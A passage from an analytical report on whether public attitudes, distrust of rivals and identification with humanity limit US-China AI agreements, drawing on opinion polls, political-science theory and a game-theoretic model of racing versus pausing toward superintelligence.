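Someone who rates their concern about China 10 rather than 5 has about 60% lower odds of preferring a multinational partnership to the US government. The odds are about 29% lower for the same difference in how much someone values US leadership, and about 62% higher for the same difference in how much they value monitoring. The paper doesn't test the comparisons in the last column, but the one for China is probably too large to be due to chance.

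Fear of China seems to reduce support for shared control of AI, though many people who fear China still choose shared control. Wanting the US to lead appears to matter less. It is also a poor measure of nationalism, since people may want the US to lead only because they fear what China would do if it led instead.

Support for US leadership remained common in 2026. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. The "extremely or very important" share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. It was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

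Many Americans also think their country is behind in AI. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced, three times as many as said the US was. They could then support an agreement out of self-interest, because a country that expects to lose a race gains from stopping it. But they would have this reason only if they expected the leading country to keep its promises.

### Trust in the other side

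Americans distrust China on AI, but this distrust does not extend to foreigners in general. For *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted each of the three to regulate AI effectively.

| | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Median of the 25 countries | 53% | 37% | 27% |

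Americans trusted the EU on AI almost exactly as much as their own country. If they distrusted foreign powers mainly because they cared too little about people abroad, they should have trusted the EU much less. The comparison isn't perfect, because the word "effectively" in the question could refer to competence as well as good intentions. But Pew Research Center also found that in all 25 countries, people with a favorable view of China were more likely to trust it on AI. In Turkey, for example, 55% of them did, compared with 21% of those with an unfavorable view. People's answers about China therefore probably reflect how they feel about the country as well as what they know about its AI rules.

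Li ran parallel surveys in the US and China. In both countries, people trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival country least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between.

*Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), a summary of an earlier talk on this research, adds that people with a "globalist perspective" trusted all the actors more, including the rival. The published paper refers to support for international cooperation, so the measure is probably closer to internationalism than to identification with humanity. Higher trust in everyone also doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between trust in one's own government and trust in the rival, since both could rise by the same amount.

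Few other surveys cover the Chinese public's views of cooperation with the US on AI. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* found that students leaned toward seeing US-China cooperation as necessary for developing AI safely, while about 26% thought that AI would develop safely whatever the level of cooperation. The students also ranked AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, so they may favor cooperation in principle without seeing it as urgent. Elite students are also a poor guide to the wider Chinese public, which preferred national to international AI rules in the seven-country experiment.

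Trust in a country can change quickly. According to the Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*, the share of Australians who trusted China to act responsibly in the world rose by eight percentage points in a year, to 28% in 2026. Researchers have struggled to raise identification with humanity at all, so trust may be easier to increase, though it could presumably fall just as fast.

Respect for China's abilities doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust it. In a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy Public First, described in The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead of the US on AI. China did not have the same lead on trust.

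### Military AI and attitudes to force

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of military AI, gives a reason to doubt that distrust of one rival explains everything. The study surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US, China and Taiwan, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human involvement.

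The strongest predictor of support for military AI was thinking that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support. Hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force in general, came second at 0.17 points. Trust in China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive, but only by about 0.05 points for each point of trust.

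These results suggest that general attitudes to force shape views of military AI more than distrust of a particular country does. However, the model controlled for hawkishness, so if distrust of China makes people more hawkish, its estimate would leave out part of the effect of that distrust. Supporting military AI also does not necessarily mean opposing cooperation, as the near-zero correlation in Zhang and Dafoe's survey shows.

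Jungherr and colleagues found slightly more support for military AI among people who saw more risk in AI and among people with more confidence in international rules. They had expected both groups to be less supportive. Perhaps some people who fear AI think their country needs it because other countries will have it. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for an arms race when people don't believe a rival would accept limits. But both results could also arise if some respondents chose high numbers on every scale.

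### Is distrust a bigger obstacle than weak identification?

The payoff example in the first section helps separate national attachment from fear of a rival. In it, country A would keep to a treaty, but country B might secretly race ahead. If A gives B's payoff a weight of w, A should sign as long as the chance of B cheating is below (1 + w)/(2 − w).

| Weight that A gives B's payoff | Highest chance of cheating at which A should sign |
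|---|---|
| −½ (A is glad when B loses) | 20% |
| 0 (A is indifferent to B) | 50% |
| ¼ | 71% |
| ½ | 100% |

Distrust raises a person's estimate of the chance that the rival will cheat, while hostility lowers the weight she gives the rival's payoff, possibly below zero. An American who thinks China has an 80% chance of cheating should refuse to sign an agreement unless she gives China's payoff a weight of at least one third. If reliable inspections reduced that chance to 30%, she could sign even if she didn't care about people in China. But an American who gave China's payoff a weight of −½ would still refuse.

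Identifying with humanity should make people care more about those abroad in general, but they might make an exception for a hostile country. This is one reason why people who score high on the IWAH might not support an agreement with China.

Distrust is probably a stronger obstacle to an AI agreement between the US and China than weak identification with humanity. Americans trust the EU about as much as their own country to regulate AI, the American and Chinese publics each trust the other's country least, and Americans who worry about China lean toward American control. An appeal to common humanity had no clear effect in 2018. Weak identification could matter more for an agreement among friendly countries that requires rich ones to bear most of the cost, because distrust would be lower and self-interest would not be enough.

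This judgment is tentative, partly because the two obstacles may overlap. Weak identification with humanity may cause some of the distrust people feel toward a rival.

A conjoint experiment could separate the explanations by varying the partner country, the inspections and the costs of an AI agreement. Before the experiment, researchers would use separate questions to measure identification with humanity, national attachment and nationalism, and would ask participants how likely they thought each partner was to cheat. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of responses among Americans.

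| Main obstacle | Agreements that should lose the most support | What should restore support |
|---|---|---|
| Weak identification with humanity | Those that cost the US more than it gains, whoever the partner is | Lower costs for the US |
| Distrust of China | Those with China that lack inspections | Reliable inspections |
| Hostility toward China, or nationalism | Those that benefit China as much as the US, even with inspections | Terms that keep the US ahead |

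Running the same experiment in China, with the US as the named rival, would show whether the obstacle is the same in both countries. Trust in a country can change within a year, so researchers could survey the same people again a year later to see whether support for an agreement changes with it.

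## Do public attitudes limit the AI agreements governments can reach?

Public attitudes have probably done little to limit AI agreements so far. The US-China agreements of late 2026 required almost nothing of ordinary people, and President Trump cited China, not voters, as his reason for not slowing AI down. Attitudes could matter much more if governments sought binding limits checked by foreign inspectors. How much more is hard to say, because most pollsters ask whether AI should slow down without mentioning rivals, drawbacks or inspections.

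### How opinion can block a treaty

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described diplomacy as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other, and each must also persuade legislators, interest groups or voters at home to accept the result. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements that these people would accept. Two countries can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

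Suppose the strictness of AI inspections is rated from 0 to 10, US senators would approve only a treaty at 6 or above because they expect cheating under anything weaker, and China's leaders would accept at most 4. No treaty is then possible, even if both presidents want one. If American opinion softened and the senators' minimum fell to 5, there would still be no treaty, but if it fell to 3, any treaty from 3 to 4 would become possible. Opinion can therefore shift a fair amount without changing what governments can agree on, and then a small further shift can make an agreement possible.

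A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the US senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Even a large public majority may not move them. In 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls had found about four in five Americans in favor. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect every secret test, and that the US could keep its weapons reliable without testing. Opponents of an AI treaty could make similar arguments.

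Voters sometimes block agreements directly. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, argued that European governments were able to deepen the European Union for a long time because most people didn't care much about it. From the early 1990s, the EU gained more visible powers, some parties began to campaign against it, and public opinion began to constrain governments. In 2005, for example, French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution.

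Identity is central to this theory. In earlier work, Hooghe and Marks found that people could be strongly attached to their nation and still support the EU. Opposition was more common among people who identified only with their nation, especially in countries whose political leaders were divided over Europe. If AI agreements work the same way, weak identification with humanity may not reduce support for an agreement until a political party gives people a reason to connect the two.

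Governments can also work around opposition. They put much of the rejected constitution into the Lisbon Treaty, and only Ireland held a referendum on that. (Irish voters rejected it in 2008 and accepted it the next year.)

### Why governments often have a free hand

Many agreements never face a vote. US presidents make most international agreements without asking the Senate for a two-thirds majority, and a channel for governments to communicate about AI incidents needs little more than officials who will respond. But Congress would probably have to pass laws to enforce binding limits on AI companies.

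People also think about AI less than polls can suggest. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, up to about a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions.

However, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. But it's easy to call an issue urgent when a pollster has just raised it. In Fabre's survey on climate and redistribution, people hardly ever brought up global inequality unprompted, even though many supported policies to reduce it.

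Data centers, a local concern, have become the prominent AI issue in major US races. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that candidates argued about them in the 2026 midterm campaigns. People who live near a data center can see it and may blame it for their electricity bills. A treaty on testing standards gives them nothing comparable to be angry or enthusiastic about.

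People with weak opinions often take cues from leaders. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg showed messages praising or criticizing one of five international organizations to almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views more than messages from the organizations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. A president who wants an AI agreement could therefore create some of the public support for it.

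American opinion on AI already differs by party, and cues from party leaders might explain why. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats are. In a September 2026 poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. However, Democrats may instead be more worried because they distrust the people now in charge of AI policy. Cues also have limits, since most Republicans still think AI is developing too fast.

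### Governments that don't face competitive elections

China's leaders don't need to win a competitive election or persuade an independent legislature to ratify a treaty. They can also discourage criticism of an agreement and use state media to praise it. Chinese respondents in the seven-country experiment preferred national AI rules, but for these reasons their preference constrains their government less than the same preference would constrain Germany's. Their preference may also be partly a result of official messages.

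But autocrats can't ignore opinion completely. *Powerful Patriots* (Jessica Chen Weiss, 2014) argues that China's leaders sometimes allow nationalist protests and sometimes stop them, depending on what they want from a dispute. They allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet. Protests can show foreign governments that a concession would be dangerous at home. But allowing them is risky, because the protesters can turn on their own government for being weak.

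This suggests that Chinese public opinion would matter most if an AI agreement looked humiliating to China. Letting a rival power inspect Chinese data centers might look that way, but exchanging incident reports with another government probably would not. Nobody seems to have tested this. Questions about nationalism and inspections are also sensitive in China, so some people may not tell an interviewer what they think.

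### What climate research suggests

Researchers have studied public support for climate treaties far more than support for AI treaties. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, the UK and the US to choose between pairs of climate agreements. They randomly varied what each agreement would cost, how countries would share the costs, how many countries would take part, and how violations would be monitored and punished.

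People preferred climate agreements that cost them less, included more countries and shared costs in ways that matched common ideas of fairness. They also preferred a small penalty for countries that missed their targets to no penalty. Some publics supported climate action more than others, but they responded similarly to changes in an agreement's design. So a government may be able to win over a skeptical public by changing an agreement's terms, without changing how people identify themselves.

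Later research mostly suggests that people like joint action. Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022) that costly climate policy had more support when other countries adopted it too. Gallego and colleagues' results on AI agreements fit this pattern. Fabre's climate survey is the main exception.

Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer (2019) ran survey experiments in the US and China and concluded that public support for the Paris climate agreement is unlikely to be undermined when other countries break their commitments. People may be less forgiving of countries that break an AI agreement, because cheating might give those countries a military advantage.

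People also seem to underestimate how much others care. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43% of their compatriots would. They underestimated the figure in every country. In a separate experiment, the same team found that Americans who learned how many others wanted to act gave more to a climate charity.

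Some of the 26-point gap may come from people overstating their willingness to give, since it is easier to tell an interviewer that you'd give 1% of your income than to give it. People who guessed 43% may therefore have been closer to what their neighbors would do.

If politicians make the same mistake about AI, they may rule out agreements that voters would accept. No survey mentioned here measured what people or politicians think others want from an AI treaty. The closest evidence is a survey cited in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), in which 58% of UK adults doubted that countries can work together effectively on AI safety. Their doubt may or may not be justified.

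### Most Americans want AI to slow down

The best recent polls agree that Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of these, 64% said the development of AI in the US was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share saying "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

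Weak opinions don't seem to explain this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports on a similar question, asked in February, that also let people answer "not sure". Sixteen percent did, but 63% still said "too quickly". The extra unsure respondents would apparently otherwise have said the pace was fine or too slow.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that worded their questions differently but all recruited people at random. In each, more people were negative about AI than positive. In one from Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. That is more than five concerned people for every excited one, up from about two in 2021.

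Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That's probably true, but the words "could potentially" cover even very unlikely threats. Someone who is somewhat concerned about a remote possibility may not want to give up anything to prevent it.

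In 34 of 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Governments in those countries may face less pressure to slow AI down, although people can feel positive about a technology and still want rules for it.

Two organizations that campaign on AI have asked more specific questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The same share wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Participants had first read short descriptions of these kinds of AI and answered questions about their benefits and risks, which the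 public as a whole has not done.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, and varied the alternative to the ban. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the other choice was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. So about two thirds of the ban's apparent support came from people who would rather have milder regulation.

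In the same survey, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Agree-disagree questions tend to produce high levels of agreement, and this one included no argument against waiting.

The AI Policy Institute also drew its sample from panels that anyone can join, and Roser excluded such polls because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample. The institute found that concern about AI rises with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, but AP-NORC found that people under 30 worried more about the speed of AI than people over 60. The questions differ, so both patterns could be real, but careless or dishonest answers from young panel members could also explain some of the conflict.

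### Slowing down together is a different question

A person who wants AI to slow down may be thinking of American companies under American law. An international agreement also raises questions such as whether rivals would have to slow down too, what her own country would give up, and who would check compliance.

Many polls about restricting AI don't mention China or any cost. For example, the company Verasight asked in 2025 about "a temporary pause" on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, to last until there are stronger regulations. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favor, 16% against and 17% not sure.

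Polls that mention China still find that voters prefer caution. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll that presented the tradeoff more directly to 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead to China as a result, and supporters outnumbered opponents among Republicans too.

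In one way, this is harsher than a treaty, because the US would accept limits and China would not. Someone willing to accept that should usually be happier if China has to slow down as well. The same polling company found in 2025 that most voters wanted to slow China's AI development, which a working agreement would do. But "stricter rules" is vague, and a voter may picture privacy laws rather than a halt to the most powerful systems.

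The difficulty is that people may doubt an agreement would work. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. After considering the threat of China leading in AI, 33% wanted the US to develop AI as quickly as possible, up 14 (presumably percentage points) from when they were first asked but still a minority.

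The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of respondents supported coordinating with allied countries on AI standards and 26% opposed it. This was the least popular with both parties' supporters of the fifteen measures it compared by party. More than 70% of each party's supporters wanted to keep AI from US adversaries, which would complicate any agreement that required sharing safety research with China.

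Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which 41% of US voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation, after reading arguments for each. For military uses such as nuclear weapons, 60% wanted international rules. In the later seven-country experiment, Americans had no clear preference. The arguments people read in 2023 may explain the difference, or opinion may have changed.

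| What people supported | Share of Americans in favor | Does the rival accept limits too? | Stated cost? | Inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause (Verasight) | 67% | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Pause until advanced AI is proven safe (Future of Life Institute) | 64% | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Stricter rules even if China takes the lead (Swartz) | Majority | No | Yes | No |
| Coordinating standards with allies (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | No, allies only | No | No |
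| International cooperation that requires ceding control (Fathom) | 34% | Not specified | Yes | No |

None of these polls asked whether people would support joint limits with a rival if the limits had a stated cost and required inspections. Support could be higher than 67%, since a pause that includes China removes the main objection to pausing. It could also be lower than 34%, if people see inspections as a loss of control and expect China to cheat anyway.

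### What governments agreed to in late 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence". The dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

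The agreement came after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter AI rules. Public concern may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did, and governments have often set up hotlines without public pressure. Voters also had very little to object to, since neither country promised to limit anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI must stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the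 talks included this commitment. Because it exists only in Bessent's description, it needs no ratification, but it also isn't binding.

Later that month, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

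Officials mostly named other countries as the obstacle to going further. Fortune reports that Trump opposed slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Earlier in the year, Bessent had said that talks with China were possible only because the US was ahead. Trump has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). That view gives him little reason to accept limits. In earlier rounds of the weapons talks, the US and Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough.

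Public opinion was not among the obstacles in these accounts. This is some evidence that it wasn't important, because negotiators have a reason to mention opposition at home. In Putnam's theory, a negotiator who can say "my senate would never accept that" may get better terms. On autonomous weapons, public opinion even pointed toward an agreement. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries, published in 2021 for a campaign against such weapons, found 61% opposed their use and 21% supported it.

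Leaders may have avoided proposing some AI agreements because they expected a public backlash, and news reports would not show that. Nobody proposed sending Chinese inspectors to data centers in Virginia, so there was no public reaction to observe.

The wish to beat China also seems stronger among officials than among voters. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. American voters seem to leave Trump more room for an agreement with China than he has used, though that may change once opponents start describing the terms.

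### When self-interest alone would be enough

If an agreement served each country's own interests, governments would not need voters to care about people abroad. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would meet that condition. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

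In the model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each country by an amount C. A country that wins after racing causes a catastrophe with probability r, which the paper sets at 15%, and a country that wins after pausing never does. Racing increases a country's chance of winning, and increases it more when there is less uncertainty (σ) about what it takes to build superintelligence.

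If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the rival races, the country should still pause when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

Suppose the countries are equally matched, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A country that races alone raises its chance to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than the 0.5 from pausing when C is above about 1.6. The table shows this case and three others, calculated from the formulas.

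| Case | Both can agree to pause if C is at least | Both will pause without needing to trust each other if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, but a smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first, but one country has a 73% chance of winning | 2.8 | 4.3 |

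Between the two numbers in each row, pausing and racing are both stable, because each country wants to do whatever the other does. Inspections would be most valuable in that range, since each country only needs to know what the other is doing. In the last row, the country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

A catastrophe that killed most people would presumably be much more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, so on these numbers two selfish governments should both pause. The important assumption is the 15%, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. But the researchers gave a range of answers to different questions, and leaders who think the danger is exaggerated won't accept the figure.

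The model also ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken, so it can't represent a leader who thinks racing is both fast and safe. If racing alone still gave an 82% chance of winning but only a 1% chance of disaster, C would have to be about 38 instead of 1.6. A country can also win while pausing, so "pause" in the model is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt.

We can add identification with humanity to the first case by weighting the rival's payoff, as in the earlier payoff example. For a mutual pause to hold, C needs to be only about 0.8 if the weight is ¼, but about 5.8 if it is −½. So caring about people abroad isn't necessary for a moratorium, but it makes one easier, and hostility makes one much harder.

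Public opinion could still matter to selfish governments if it changed how seriously leaders take the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, though they think the conditions for a moratorium are currently limited. Most of their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, under Biden, who was more worried about AI than Trump is. They also acknowledge that a party facing an election may put short-term politics ahead of the country's long-term interests.

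### What each kind of agreement would ask of people

The more an agreement requires of people, the less we can tell from existing polls whether they would accept it. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with narrow technical problems, because the US, China and the EU tell such different stories about what AI is for. That would also avoid most public opposition, since few people have strong feelings about how engineers test a model.

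The table lists five arrangements, from least to most demanding. In a joint project, several countries would build the most advanced AI together instead of competing, much as European countries share the particle physics laboratory CERN.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the public | Evidence of support | Main obstacle apart from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost nothing | No poll, but the US and China agreed to one in September 2026 | Governments may hide accidents that reveal what their systems can do |
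| Common testing standards | Accepting later releases and rules partly written abroad | 55% of US likely voters for coordinating with allies; nothing comparable for rivals | Tests can reveal military or commercial secrets |
| Inspection body | Letting foreign inspectors into the country's data centers | People choosing between agreements favored some forms of enforcement, but nobody asked about inspections of their own country | Inspectors need reliable methods that don't expose secrets |
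| Binding limits | Giving up some benefits of AI, and perhaps a lead | 64–67% of Americans for a pause with no stated cost; most voters for stricter rules even if China leads | Each government fears that the other will cheat |
| Joint project | Paying for powerful AI and sharing control of it | Many Americans in RAND's survey trusted a multinational partnership, but it might include only allies | Governments would have to share technology with military uses |

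The public would probably oppose inspections and joint projects most strongly, because politicians can point to foreigners inside the country's laboratories. Support for binding limits would depend a lot on timing. People who accept a pause while AI is mostly a worry may change their minds once it delays a new cancer drug, and a serious accident could increase support for limits within days.
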